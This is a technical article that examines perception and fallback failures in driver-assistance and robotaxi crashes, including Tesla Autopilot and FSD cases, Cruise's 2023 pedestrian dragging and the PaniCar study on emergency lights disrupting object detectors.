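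Earlier in the same drive, the software had detected other vehicles. About 15 minutes in, it detected one some 120 yards ahead. Twenty minutes later it detected another merging 70 yards ahead and tracked it as it drove away. The merging vehicle, at least, was moving, and radar detects moving vehicles much more easily, so these detections do not show how well the camera could pick out a stopped car in the dark.

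Near the end of the trip, the Tesla approached emergency vehicles at the side of the road. Autopilot was not designed to treat them as obstacles because they were not in a lane. Seconds later, other police cars were visibly blocking the Tesla's lane, but the logs had no record of them. According to the Journal, the software first detected something in its path 2.5 seconds and 37 yards before the crash. Autopilot tried to slow the car and then disengaged.

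Those two figures cannot both apply to the same moment. A car travelling at 54 mph covers 66 yards in 2.5 seconds, and a faster car covers more. The difference matters because the alarm deadline falls between the two. The table assumes the Tesla was still travelling at 64 mph when it detected the police cars.

| | If the 2.5 seconds is right | If the 37 yards is right |
|---|---|---|
| Distance left | 72 m | 34 m |
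| Time left at 64 mph | 2.5 s | 1.2 s |
| Result of braking at 7 m/s² after a 0.4 s delay | Stops about 2 m short | Hits at about 50 mph |

If the 2.5-second figure is correct, the software detected the police cars just early enough to stop, and weak braking also contributed to the crash. Slowing from 64 to 54 mph in that time takes a deceleration of only 1.8 m/s². If the distance figure is correct, the software detected the cars too late, and braking could only have softened the impact. Detecting them at 120 yards, the range of the earlier detection, would have left 3.8 seconds, enough time for automatic braking to stop the car and barely enough for an attentive driver to do so.

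Experts who reviewed the footage for the Journal blamed the flashing emergency lights, which they said had created a hazy image that the software probably did not recognise as a stopped vehicle. They also said that radar has trouble telling stationary obstacles apart, which left detection mainly to the cameras. The Journal reported no disagreement between the cameras in this crash.

This explanation is an inference from video. The logs were partial and, as at Culver City, do not show whether the software missed the police cars or detected them and filtered them out. The Journal also found that emergency lights were flashing in at least six of eight crashes for which it had reports. But vehicles at emergency scenes usually have their lights on, so the proportion could easily be the same even if the lights made no difference.

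The injured officers sued Tesla, which denied their allegations and said the driver was at fault. Later in 2021, Tesla released an update meant to improve detection of emergency vehicles. At least one of the crashes under investigation happened after the update.

### How flashing lights affect object detectors

In *PaniCar* (2025), Feldman, Shams and colleagues tested whether emergency lights can disrupt detection. The researchers, most of them at Ben-Gurion University in Israel, fitted red and blue lights to a white Honda Civic and filmed it with the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3. The lights were off for the first 15 seconds and on for the next 15. They then ran each frame through four widely used open-source detectors: YOLO, SSD, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN.

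The detectors' confidence that the Civic was a car stayed above 0.9 with the lights off but fluctuated with them on, and the scores from YOLO, SSD and Faster R-CNN sometimes dropped below 0.4. In one pair of frames, SSD scored the car at 0.98 with the lights off and 0.03 with them on, so a threshold of 0.5 would have removed the car from SSD's output in the second frame.

Flare from the lights changes the car's colours in the image, and the changes come and go with the flashing. The researchers used a light sensor to measure a blue emergency light, which flashed about 1.3 times a second. In a separate recording of a blue light, the detectors' scores varied at the same rate, confirming the link between the flashing and the scores.

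The size of the effect depended on the equipment and the surroundings. With one blue light, Faster R-CNN still gave the car a score above 0.9 in 90% of frames. With a red and blue set, the score fell below 0.4 in about 20% of frames. In a test with a parked Ford Fiesta, Faster R-CNN's lowest score was 0.95 in bright daylight and 0.59 in complete darkness. Slower shutter speeds widened the swings in the score, but the camera's frame rate made no difference.

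The team tried three trackers, which link detections over time and so might bridge the gaps. The tracked car's scores dipped just as they had without tracking.

Their proposed remedy, Caracetamol, adds a denoiser and a second detector to an existing detector. The denoiser, a network trained to remove flare, cleans each frame and passes it to the second detector, a copy of the original retrained on night images with artificial emergency lights. The original detector still processes the untouched frame, and a final step combines both sets of results, so none of the original's detections are lost.

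| Detector | Average score, before and after | Frames scoring above 0.5, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.50 → 0.71 | 51% → 100% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.63 → 0.81 | 71% → 95% |
| SSD | 0.49 → 0.56 | 47% → 56% |

The team got these results on YouTube videos of real emergency vehicles. For Faster R-CNN, retraining alone raised the average to 0.80, so the denoiser added almost nothing. For YOLOv3, retraining alone reached only 0.54, and most of the gain came from combining it with the denoiser. The denoiser takes about 5 milliseconds per frame, which is fast enough for driving. However, the evaluation measured only how highly the detectors scored real vehicles. Combining the outputs of two detectors can also combine their false detections, which the team did not count.

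### Could the lights explain the Texas crash?

Several circumstances fit this explanation. It was dark, the police lights were flashing, and the radar could not reliably detect a stopped vehicle. NHTSA has acknowledged that some driver assistance systems "have not responded appropriately" when emergency lights were flashing in their path, according to a WIRED article republished by Ben-Gurion University as *Emergency Vehicle Lights Can Screw Up a Car's Automated Driving System*.

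The team did not test a production driving system. They used the Tesla only for its camera footage, and five of the other six driver assistance products were dashcams sold on Amazon, which they also used only as cameras. Tesla's own detector may handle flare much better or worse than the open-source ones. On a web page about an earlier version of the study, called EpileptiCar, Feldman and colleagues answer the question of whether the effect caused the Tesla crashes with "We do not know."

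Ben Nassi, one of the researchers, told WIRED he had suspected the lights from the start because ambulances, police cars and fire trucks have different shapes and sizes, so the type of vehicle could not be the cause. But the vehicles were also stationary, and the crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia show that a system can fail to respond to stopped cars without emergency lights.

The flash rate is another difficulty. At 1.3 flashes a second, a camera taking 36 frames a second, like the Tesla's in the study, captures about 28 frames per flash. If a fifth of those frames, all in one stretch, fell below the threshold, the detector would still find the car in about 22 consecutive frames, enough even for a tracker that requires five detections in a row. To hide a police car for several seconds, the flashing would have to suppress the score for most of each cycle.

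That could happen at longer range. The tests covered distances from 3 to 30 metres, and the average score was highest at 10 metres and fell beyond that. At 64 mph the Tesla needed to detect the police cars from about 70 metres away, where a car is much smaller in the image and the flare may cover more of it. Nobody has published a test at that distance. The experiments make the experts' explanation of the Texas crash plausible but cannot confirm it. A far better test would be to run the crash footage through the car's original software, once as recorded and once with the flare removed, and Tesla is best placed to do it.

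As at Williston, the cause also affects whether the detector's scores would have shown uncertainty. Flashing lights would have made the scores swing widely before the crash, but they may not have swung if they were low throughout or if a later rule discarded the police cars.

### The overturned truck in Fontana

At about 2:30 a.m. on 5 May 2021, Steven Hendrickson, 35, was driving to work through Fontana, California, with his Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot. The car hit an overturned truck, and he died. The Journal obtained video and partial data from the crash for a second investigation, published in 2024.

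Tesla said the car had warned Hendrickson 19 times to keep his hands on the wheel and had started braking before impact. If the car did brake, the software had detected something in its path by then, but the investigation doesn't give the time of that detection or the car's speed. Without those, nobody can tell whether the detection came before the alarm deadline or in the last fraction of a second.

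Phil Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, was one of the experts who studied the material, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla's Autopilot Still Sucks Because Elon Only Wants To Use Cameras*. Koopman said such systems go wrong when, for example, nobody has trained them on pictures of an overturned double trailer. The truck had some lights on, but in unusual positions. A person would have concluded that something big was in the road, even without knowing what it was.

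This is close to NHTSA's explanation of the Williston crash, which was that the camera system had learned to recognise vehicles from behind. A trailer on its side presents its roof or underside to an approaching car, and neither looks much like the back of a truck. The explanation is reasonable, but Koopman was describing the kind of error that such systems make. Confirming that it happened in this crash would require Tesla's training images or the detector's scores for the truck.

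The Journal's example of cameras disagreeing comes from another 2021 Autopilot crash near Los Angeles, similar to the one in Fontana, for which an anonymous hacker supplied raw data. When a crashed pickup truck came into view, one of the Tesla's cameras detected it and another did not. The car never recognised the pickup as an obstacle and hit it at full speed. The Journal did not report a camera disagreement in the Fontana crash.

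John Bernal, a former Tesla employee who had labelled training images, told the Journal that poorly calibrated cameras were a wider problem. A truck that one camera showed on the road could appear six feet further ahead or behind in another camera's view, or five feet above the ground. Tesla fired Bernal in 2022 after he posted videos of Autopilot failures, which may bias his account, but he had worked directly with the images he described.

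Small disagreements between cameras are hard to avoid. Suppose the software judges distance from the point where an object meets the road, using a camera 1.4 metres above the ground. For an object 50 metres away, that point is only 1.6 degrees below the horizontal, and tilting the camera by 0.06 degrees shifts the estimated distance by nearly two metres. Software that compares cameras therefore has to tolerate some mismatch. A pickup missing from one camera's output is a much bigger discrepancy, and a consistency check could in principle have raised an alarm. Whether that would have been practical depends on how often Tesla's cameras disagree this much on an empty road, which nobody outside the company knows.

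### How the Journal matched 222 crashes

Since 2021, NHTSA has required carmakers to report serious crashes involving driver assistance. By the time of the second investigation, Tesla had reported more than 1,000, but many details were hidden from the public. The Journal reconstructed 222 crashes by matching Tesla's submissions to crash reports it collected from states.

In 44 of these crashes, a Tesla on Autopilot veered suddenly. In another 31, or 14%, it failed to stop or yield for an obstacle ahead. The failures to stop accounted for the most serious injuries and deaths. One of these failures occurred in Orlando, Florida, where a Model 3 drove into the back of a police car stopped to help a disabled vehicle.

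The 222 crashes are the ones that reporters could match, not a random sample, so the 14% may not hold for all of Tesla's reports. The software also may not have missed all 31 obstacles because, as with NHTSA's 211 frontal crashes, a failure to stop does not show what the software had detected.

Finding that out requires data from the car's internal computer. According to Carscoops' *New Investigation Suggests Tesla And NHTSA Withheld Info Surrounding Autopilot Crashes*, Tesla says it shares crash data when the police or a lawsuit requires it, and owners can download some data themselves, though the downloads do not show the exact decisions Autopilot made. Journalists got some of their information through a dealer in wrecked Teslas, who sent Autopilot computers to a hacker to extract the data. Hendrickson's widow had not received the data from her husband's car more than a year after her lawyers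 asked for it. Tesla said it was gathering the material.

### Key Largo 2019: a parked car that the software had detected

In a crash in Key Largo, Florida, by contrast, the software had detected the vehicle that the car hit. In 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S home on Autopilot when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and, at about 60 mph, hit a Chevrolet Tahoe parked on the far side. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing next to the Tahoe, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

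Her family and Angulo sued Tesla, and the case, *Benavides v. Tesla*, went to trial in Miami in July 2025. According to Particle News' *Miami Jury Hears Tesla Autopilot Spotted Parked SUV but Did Not Brake*, the plaintiffs presented car data showing that Autopilot detected the parked Tahoe but neither warned the driver nor braked. That summary is not ideal evidence because it gets other details wrong, such as replacing the stop sign with a red light. It is less clear whether the software also detected Benavides.

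Tesla answered that McGee had overridden the system. He was pressing the accelerator, which took the car to 62 mph in a 45 mph zone and stopped cruise control from managing its speed. Tesla's lawyer added that McGee had driven safely through the same junction almost 50 times in that car, and that only his behaviour had changed. But those earlier trips are weak evidence for Autopilot. Tesla's instructions excluded roads with stop signs, so McGee had presumably stopped the car himself.

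The two sides also argued about an alert that sounded 1.65 seconds before impact, when automatic steering shut off. The Star's *Tesla spars in court over Autopilot alert two seconds before crash* (2025) reported that Tesla's lawyer said the alert gave McGee enough time to avoid the crash or at least make it less severe. McGee braked 0.55 seconds before impact. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor who testified for the plaintiffs, accepted that he might have been responding to the alert but said his reaction was too slow for her to be sure.

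When the alert sounded, it was almost impossible to avoid the crash by braking. The car was travelling at 62 mph about 46 metres from the Tahoe, and it needed 55 metres to stop at 7 m/s², even with no reaction time. A driver with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds would have needed the alert about 3.5 seconds before impact. Tesla's claim about reducing the severity is easier to defend, since any earlier braking would have lowered the impact speed.

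If the plaintiffs' data are right, the failure lay at least partly after perception. Neither a better detector nor a monitor for low confidence in the Tahoe detection would have changed the outcome. The outcome depended on the rule for what the car does when it detects an obstacle while the driver is pressing the accelerator. Giving the driver priority is usually sensible, because a person may be accelerating to escape a hazard that the car has misjudged. But McGee wasn't looking at the road, and the car had some evidence of this. In the three months he had owned it, he had received 23 "strikeouts", which are Autopilot lockouts for ignoring its warnings. One came on the same drive, and he could clear each one by shifting into park and then back into drive.

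According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, the judge let the jury consider two possible design defects. Autopilot would operate on roads it was not designed for, and it arguably did too little to keep drivers attentive. Alan Moore, a crash reconstruction specialist, testified that the crash would not have happened if Tesla had blocked Autopilot on such roads. The jury found against Tesla in August 2025, and the case cost the company $243 million. Tesla said the verdict was wrong.

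The lead police investigator tried to get the Autopilot data from Tesla but never received it, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Crash Trial*. Tesla said during the lawsuit that it could not find the data. The plaintiffs' lawyers then turned to a hacker known as greentheonly, who within minutes found key data marked for deletion in a copy of the Autopilot computer's contents, the Washington Post reported in an article quoted by FlowingData (2025). After seeing the evidence, Tesla said it had made a mistake and had honestly believed the data did not exist, Michigan Public (2025) reported.

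### What Tesla's crash reports still leave out

Tesla was still withholding most of the useful detail in its federal crash reports in late 2026. Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, last updated on 15 October, found that Tesla had redacted the narrative (the written description of the crash) in 99.9% of its reports. Tesla has submitted nearly 4,000 reports, so only about four narratives would be readable. Its reports make up about 85% of all those for Level 2 systems. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of their narratives.

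Tesla also hides the software version and whether the road was within the system's operational design domain. It classes all three fields as confidential business information and argues that releasing them would harm it financially. The other carmakers' practice suggests that a company can give a basic account of a crash without revealing technical secrets, which it has a legitimate interest in protecting. NHTSA has also withheld some details, citing its legal duty to protect personal privacy.

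The fields still visible include the city, month, vehicle, speed and time. Electrek used them to match the reports to local news stories. By October it had identified nine fatal crashes not previously known publicly to involve driver assistance. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three more in November. These matches show that a system was on, but not what it detected.

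In two of the nine, the missing narrative could bear directly on false alarms. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes a Model 3 that stopped completely in a live freeway lane in Florida in October 2025, and another that did the same in Arizona later that month. Other vehicles hit both cars from behind, killing their drivers. Tesla's reports confirm that driver assistance was on and list the speed as 0 mph. The cars may have braked for hazards that were not there, or stopped because their drivers had become unresponsive, but Tesla has blacked out the part of each report most likely to show which.

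## San Francisco 2023: a driverless car that misread its own collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman crossing 5th Street in San Francisco and threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph and stopped with her underneath. A twentieth of a second later it started moving again to pull over, dragging her 20 feet (6 metres) before it stopped. She survived with severe injuries. The Nissan's driver fled.

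Nobody was in the Cruise car, and its remote staff stepped in only when the software requested help. The software therefore had to recognize on its own that the car had hit someone and decide what to do next. It detected the collision but misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and this mistake led the car to drag her.

The fullest record is Cruise's *Informational Filing Concerning Public Release of Quinn Emanuel Investigation Report* (2024), which contains a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical annex by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Cruise commissioned both and redacted much of the annex, so the public can read times, speeds and conclusions but no confidence scores. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, merged the two documents' timelines and advised readers to assume that both put Cruise in the best possible light.

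### From a steady track to an unidentified object

The car's lidar detected the woman 38.3 seconds before the car hit her, when she was still on the pavement. The software correctly labelled her as a pedestrian and tracked her steadily until after the Nissan hit her.

| Time before the Cruise car hit her | Cruise car's speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 7.9 s | 5.5 mph | She enters the crosswalk against the signal |
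| 5.3 s | 13.5 mph | She leaves the Cruise car's lane |
| 4.7 s | 15 mph | She stops in the Nissan's lane, blocked by oncoming traffic |
| 2.9 s | 17.6 mph | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| 2.0 s | 17.6 mph | Tracking becomes intermittent |
| 1.17 s | 17.9 mph | She separates from the Nissan |
| 0.78 s | 18.4 mph | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 6.6 m ahead |
| 0.41 s | About 19 mph | Software predicts a collision |
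| 0.25 s | 19.1 mph | Software orders braking and steering |
| 0 s | 18.6 mph | Impact |

By 4.8 seconds before impact, the software's predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them. But the software checked those paths only for conflicts with the Cruise car's own route and, according to Exponent, "did not consider the potential of a collision" between the other two. It had labeled both correctly and tracked them steadily, so there was probably little uncertainty for a monitor to detect, even though a serious accident was about to happen in the next lane.

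The woman landed on the Nissan's hood and tumbled onto its roof. During those 1.7 seconds the Cruise software began to lose track of her, and it last labelled her a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before impact. It still detected something in the road ahead and braked hard, because Cruise had programmed it to treat unidentified objects like this as possible pedestrians. This was a better rule than Uber's at Tempe, where the software treated an unidentified object as stationary. But the Cruise software braked so late that the car slowed by only 0.5 mph before impact.

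### Could the car have avoided her?

Exponent calculated that the software had to command braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact to avoid hitting the pedestrian. She landed in the lane at that same moment, so the software would have had to react instantly. A car braking at 7 m/s² from 18.4 mph stops in 4.8 metres, so the 0.78 seconds would have included about 0.2 seconds for the brakes to respond. With a processing delay of 0.4 seconds, the software would have had to raise the alarm about one second before impact, when she was not yet in the lane.

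The software had better chances to avoid the collision earlier. When the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the Cruise car was about 23 metres from the point where it would hit her, and it could have stopped in less than 8 metres, even with the processing delay. Exponent nevertheless wrote that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's impact. In the unredacted pages, Exponent does not explain how this conclusion fits with its own deadline of 0.78 seconds.

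Exponent also concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her, because people take two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night. Koopman criticised the annex for comparing the car with a fast robot at some points and with an ordinary driver at others. His criticism is fair, because companies often cite quick reactions as a reason to trust driverless cars.

Koopman also objected to how the car approached the crosswalk. It more than doubled its speed while the woman was walking across its lane, because it predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. That prediction was correct, but California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. Driving slower would also have given the car more room to stop if something unexpected happened. If it had held 13.5 mph after she left its lane, then by a rough calculation it would have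 been 13 metres from the collision point when she landed. It would have needed about 7 metres to stop, even reacting as slowly as it did.

### Why the software inferred a side collision

After a collision, Cruise's software either stopped the car where it was or pulled it over. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) lists the factors in that decision, including what the car had hit, where on the car the impact was and how severe it seemed.

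According to Exponent, the software registered a collision when its sensor data crossed a threshold. It then sorted the object into one of two groups: motor vehicles and other large objects, or vulnerable road users such as pedestrians. Anything that was not a vehicle or large object went into the second group, even if the software had not identified it. Finally, the software used the object's tracked position just before the collision to estimate whether the impact was at the front, the rear or one of the sides.

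The woman was lying face down just ahead of the car, where its body hid all of her from the lidar except one leg, which was bent up and out towards the next lane. From this partial view, the software wrongly placed her beside the car and classed the impact as a side collision. It therefore chose the response for a less severe collision, which was to pull over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop.

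The car was already in the outermost lane, so it could have met that requirement without moving. But its map mislabelled the lane's edge, and the software determined that the car still had to find somewhere to stop. Exponent considers the side-collision error the root cause and the map error a contributing factor. On this account, a correct map might have kept the car still even though the software had misidentified where the impact occurred.

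The software treated every struck object in the second group as a possible person, so losing the label "pedestrian" did not affect this decision. The dragging resulted from an error about her position. Better label scores would not have corrected that error, and a monitor that checked only those scores could have missed it.

The crash fits the definition of a confident misperception, with a complication similar to Tempe's. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The intermittent tracking was a sign of trouble, but the collision software still produced a definite classification of side impact, and the car acted on it almost at once.

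### Signals of a person under the car

The car had other information that conflicted with a simple side collision.

| Signal | Time after impact | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The woman's earlier track and the Nissan hitting her | Available before impact | Did not keep the car stationary |
| Her feet and lower legs in the left side camera's view | From impact until the final stop | Software briefly detected her legs but never labelled or tracked them |
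| Anti-lock braking as the left front wheel ran over her | 0.23 s | Did not keep the car stationary |
| Traction control as her body resisted the car's movement | 3.8 s | Car kept pulling over |
| Left rear wheel's rotation out of step with the others | 5.8 s | Triggered a stop |

The car moved off 1.83 seconds after impact, so the wheel signals at 3.8 and 5.8 seconds came too late to prevent the dragging. The other three signals were available in time. Anti-lock braking alone is weak evidence because it can also activate in an ordinary hard stop. It is much stronger evidence when a person has just disappeared from the road ahead and the car has registered a collision.

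The side camera offered more direct evidence, a view of the pedestrian's legs sticking out from under the car. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, suggests that Cruise had not trained the software on such images. He argues that recognising the legs in this view would have been enough to avoid the dragging, without a sensor underneath the car. This is plausible, but such images are rare, and Cruise would have had to anticipate the situation to create them.

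A consistency check might have been easier to build. A person the car has tracked for half a minute cannot vanish from the road, so the software could have stored her last known position and kept the car stopped until it located her. Koopman recommends a similar rule, under which a car must locate every vulnerable road user, including anyone underneath it, before it moves after a collision. The rule would sometimes delay the car when someone had only walked out of view, but that delay is reasonable after a collision.

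The car eventually stopped because its software treated the mismatch between the wheel signals as a malfunction, not because it recognised a person. The software entered a degraded state, in which the car slows to a stop. By then the car had reached 7.7 mph, and it took another three seconds to come to rest, with a rear tyre on the woman's legs. Without that response, the car might have continued pulling over for up to 100 feet.

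This check compared the wheels with each other, so it did not require information about the woman's position. Because it could detect the problem only once the car was moving, it limited the dragging but could not prevent it.

### Why the cautious response caused harm

Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over as a fallback after this type of collision, and said the manoeuvre was meant to "minimize safety risks and other disruption". SAE International calls the stable, stopped state at the end of such a fallback a minimal risk condition. Koopman notes that, despite the name, the standard does not require the remaining risk to be the lowest possible.

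The fallback depended on the same perception that had already failed. The software chose the manoeuvre using an incorrect position for the woman, and carried it out because it was not tracking her under the car. If someone had been lying a few metres ahead in full view of the sensors, the car might have detected them and waited.

A confidence monitor might not have prevented this harm. If the monitor had detected the unstable tracking and made the car pull over, it would have caused the same harm.

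*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a manoeuvre made without analysing the environment cannot count as a minimal risk manoeuvre. The principle is sound but was not enough here, because Cruise's software analysed the environment but misread it. A safer system would also check whether the fallback needs information that its failed part can no longer supply. Staying still needs much less of that information than pulling over.

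The decision was also not urgent, because the car had already stopped, on a street with a 25 mph limit. It had requested remote assistance but pulled over without waiting for a response. Waiting would have given the remote staff time to look. They connected within about five seconds of the impact, while the pullover was still under way. Cruise's interview notes record one operator describing the "ped flung onto hood" and audible bumps, though Quinn Emanuel could not interview the operators to verify this.

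Koopman recommends that the car wait briefly for remote help after a collision, even when it is blocking traffic. He also argues that a safety driver in the car could have prevented the dragging. Neither a remote operator nor a safety driver would depend on the software's estimate of the woman's position, although the remote operator would still depend on the car's cameras.

### The recall and its limits

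Cruise recalled the collision detection software in 950 vehicles in November 2023. Its recall report described a defect that could make a car pull over when it should stay still, for example after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in front of it. Cruise said the car "would have remained stationary" in the San Francisco crash if it had been running the updated software.

The recall report does not explain how the new software determines when the car should remain stationary. Cruise may have improved its estimate of the impact location or widened the set of collisions after which the car does not move. The second change would be more robust because it would still work when the location estimate was wrong. Cruise's statement covers only the second movement and does not suggest that the update would have prevented the first impact.

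Cruise estimated that, because of the defect, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet of 950 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would cover 10 million miles in about three and a half months and 100 million in just under three years.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, and Cruise paused its driverless fleet two days later. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise had failed to point out the dragging in its first meetings with regulators. NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, and its *ODI Resume* (2025) cites the recall and the end of Cruise's operations.

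Four months later, a similar weakness appeared in a robotaxi run by another company, Zoox. On 8 May 2025, a person on an electric scooter ran into the stopped robotaxi in San Francisco and fell to the ground beside it. The robotaxi then began to move but did not touch the rider. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), at very low speeds the software could fail to keep detecting a person lying next to the vehicle. Zoox updated all 270 affected vehicles. It said the risk did not arise at higher speeds, partly because a separate system detected impacts and alerted remote staff.

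### What staying put costs

In the Cruise crash, staying put would almost certainly have been safer. The car would have blocked a city lane until help arrived, but it would not have dragged the woman. Exponent agreed that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

*Automated vehicles* (2026) notes that stopping in a motorway traffic lane is usually unsafe, so the car has a strong reason to rejoin traffic or reach the shoulder. The paper recommends that a remote operator first check whether the car can move safely, because a faulty vehicle could swerve into an even more dangerous lane. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) notes that stopping relies on the assumption that less movement means less risk. This holds only if other road users can adapt to a stationary vehicle.

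Stopped cars can also block emergency crews. San Francisco's emergency services had complained dozens of times about robotaxis before the Cruise crash, including about blocked roads. Koopman suggests that such criticism may have led Cruise to program its cars to pull over immediately, though the published investigation does not confirm this.

Waiting for a person can cause delays when many cars need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's robotaxis froze and caused traffic jams. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reported that the cars had handled 7,000 dark traffic signals but sometimes asked for confirmation before proceeding. A commentary published by Stanford's CIS research centre quotes Waymo's explanation that a surge of these requests created a backlog. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk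 in emergencies* (2025) warned that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could block roads in an earthquake or fire.

A rule to wait after hitting a possible pedestrian would apply far less often than a rule to ask for help at dark traffic signals. NHTSA reviewed 2,759 reports about how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians and after collisions, and found five collisions with pedestrians, three of which caused injuries. The rule would cause more than five waits, because the car would also stop after hitting unidentified objects that turned out to be harmless. Nobody has published the total, but avoiding another dragging would probably justify the delays.

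Waymo followed this approach in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, when one of its driverless cars hit a nine-year-old who ran into the road from between stopped vehicles. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account. The car braked and stopped in its lane, and a remote worker called emergency services before directing it to the kerb. The child had minor injuries and had walked to the side of the road. This made the scene much easier to assess than the one in San Francisco, but the car still had human help in assessing it.

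## Tesla crashes in glare, fog and dust: a warning system that did not warn

Since mid-2021, Tesla customers' cars have had software meant to notice when glare, fog or dust degrades the camera images and to warn the driver. NHTSA calls this runtime check the degradation detection system, and is investigating nine crashes in which the system seems to have warned too late or not at all.

All nine crashes involved Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers and controls speed on city streets as well as highways. Despite the name, FSD is a Level 2 system that relies on cameras alone. Tesla introduced the check when it began to phase out radar.

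### Rimrock, November 2023

Johna Story, 71, who was hit on Interstate 17 near Rimrock, Arizona, is the only person known to have died in the nine crashes. CBS News' *Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" system faces probe after pedestrian death* gives the state police account. An earlier collision had left two vehicles in the left lane, and Story and another person had stopped their Toyota 4Runner and got out to direct traffic. Just after 5 p.m. on 27 November, shortly before sunset, a 2021 Tesla Model Y hit the Toyota and Story. Police said that sun glare contributed to both collisions, and they did not charge the Tesla driver because the sun had been in his eyes. NHTSA dates the crash to 28 November, perhaps because it was already past midnight in Universal Time.

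In the Tesla's video, which Bloomberg obtained and Carscoops describes, the low sun hides the road ahead, but a car in the right lane slows down, other vehicles are parked on the shoulder and a bystander waves at traffic. The Tesla veers left and then back towards the road before the impact. The driver wrote to police that by the time he saw the stopped cars, he "had no place to go to avoid them".

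Neither his statement nor the police report mentions FSD. NHTSA lists the crash as one with FSD engaged, which is good evidence that it was on shortly before impact. But NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) counts any crash in which the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, so the listing does not establish whether the driver or the software made the final swerve. NHTSA has not published what the software detected at Rimrock or whether the check ever triggered.

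The sun that degraded the camera images also blinded the driver, so handing him control at the last moment would have achieved little. A warning could have helped if it had made him slow down before he could see the stopped cars.

Story's daughter sued Tesla and the driver. They settled in 2026 on undisclosed terms, according to Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona*. A trial might have revealed the car's data, as one did after the Key Largo crash.

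### What NHTSA found

On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation, PE24031, into whether Tesla's FSD responded properly to poor visibility. The investigation covered about 2.4 million cars. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes that happened after a Tesla on FSD entered an area of glare, fog or airborne dust.

On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering 3.2 million cars. The agency must take this step before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. By then the count had risen to nine crashes, and NHTSA planned to analyse six more incidents. It had also narrowed the alleged defect to the check's suspected failure to detect degraded visibility and warn the driver.

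NHTSA set out its findings in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) and a companion document with the same title. In the crashes it had reviewed, the system's check for impaired cameras missed common conditions that impaired them, or the driver got no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes of this kind, and in each of those FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA describes this last failure in reference to the additional crashes, so it may not apply to all nine.

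The published findings do not show how many crashes involved a check that never triggered and how many involved one that triggered too late. These are different failures. If the check never triggered, the car made two confident errors, failing to detect the vehicle and treating a degraded image as usable. If the alert came a second before impact, the software had registered a problem, but at 65 mph an attentive driver needs the alert about 3.6 seconds before impact to stop in time.

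The software may also have detected the problem without alerting the driver. In both of its information requests, NHTSA asks Tesla to count the visibility alerts on each crash trip, including "non-driver facing" ones. If the car logged such an alert without showing it, the fault lay in how the software responded to what it had detected.

These remain concerns in an open investigation, and NHTSA has not concluded that the cars have a defect.

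### How the check seems to work

Tesla has not published a description of the check. The best clues are the questions in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a 24-part letter that the agency sent on 2 July after studying Tesla's earlier, confidential answers. NHTSA asks about two updates, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". For each, it asks how many training images showed fog, glare or dust, where Tesla set the classification threshold, and how many correct and false detections the software made. It also asks what confidence value triggers each alert to the driver.

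These questions suggest that the system is an image classifier trained on labelled examples. It would score each camera image for degraded visibility and raise an alert when the score passed a threshold. The name "Ranker" may mean that the newer version orders images by how degraded they are, but that is a guess. NHTSA also asks how the system identifies an obscured view, so the agency may not have had a full explanation.

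Judging whether an image is good enough is a different task from judging whether the software has missed something in it.

| Camera image | Software detects everything ahead | Software misses an object |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | No alert | No alert |
| Degraded, and the check detects this | Alert that seems unnecessary | Alert, perhaps in time |
| Degraded, but the check scores it as normal | No alert | No alert |

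A visibility check can respond to glare or fog in the same way whether the hidden object is a pedestrian, a fire truck or an overturned trailer, even if the detector was never trained to recognise that object. But it does not help when the image is clear and the detector still misses the object. At Williston, for example, it would probably have given no warning if the camera software failed because it had been trained to recognise only the rears of vehicles.

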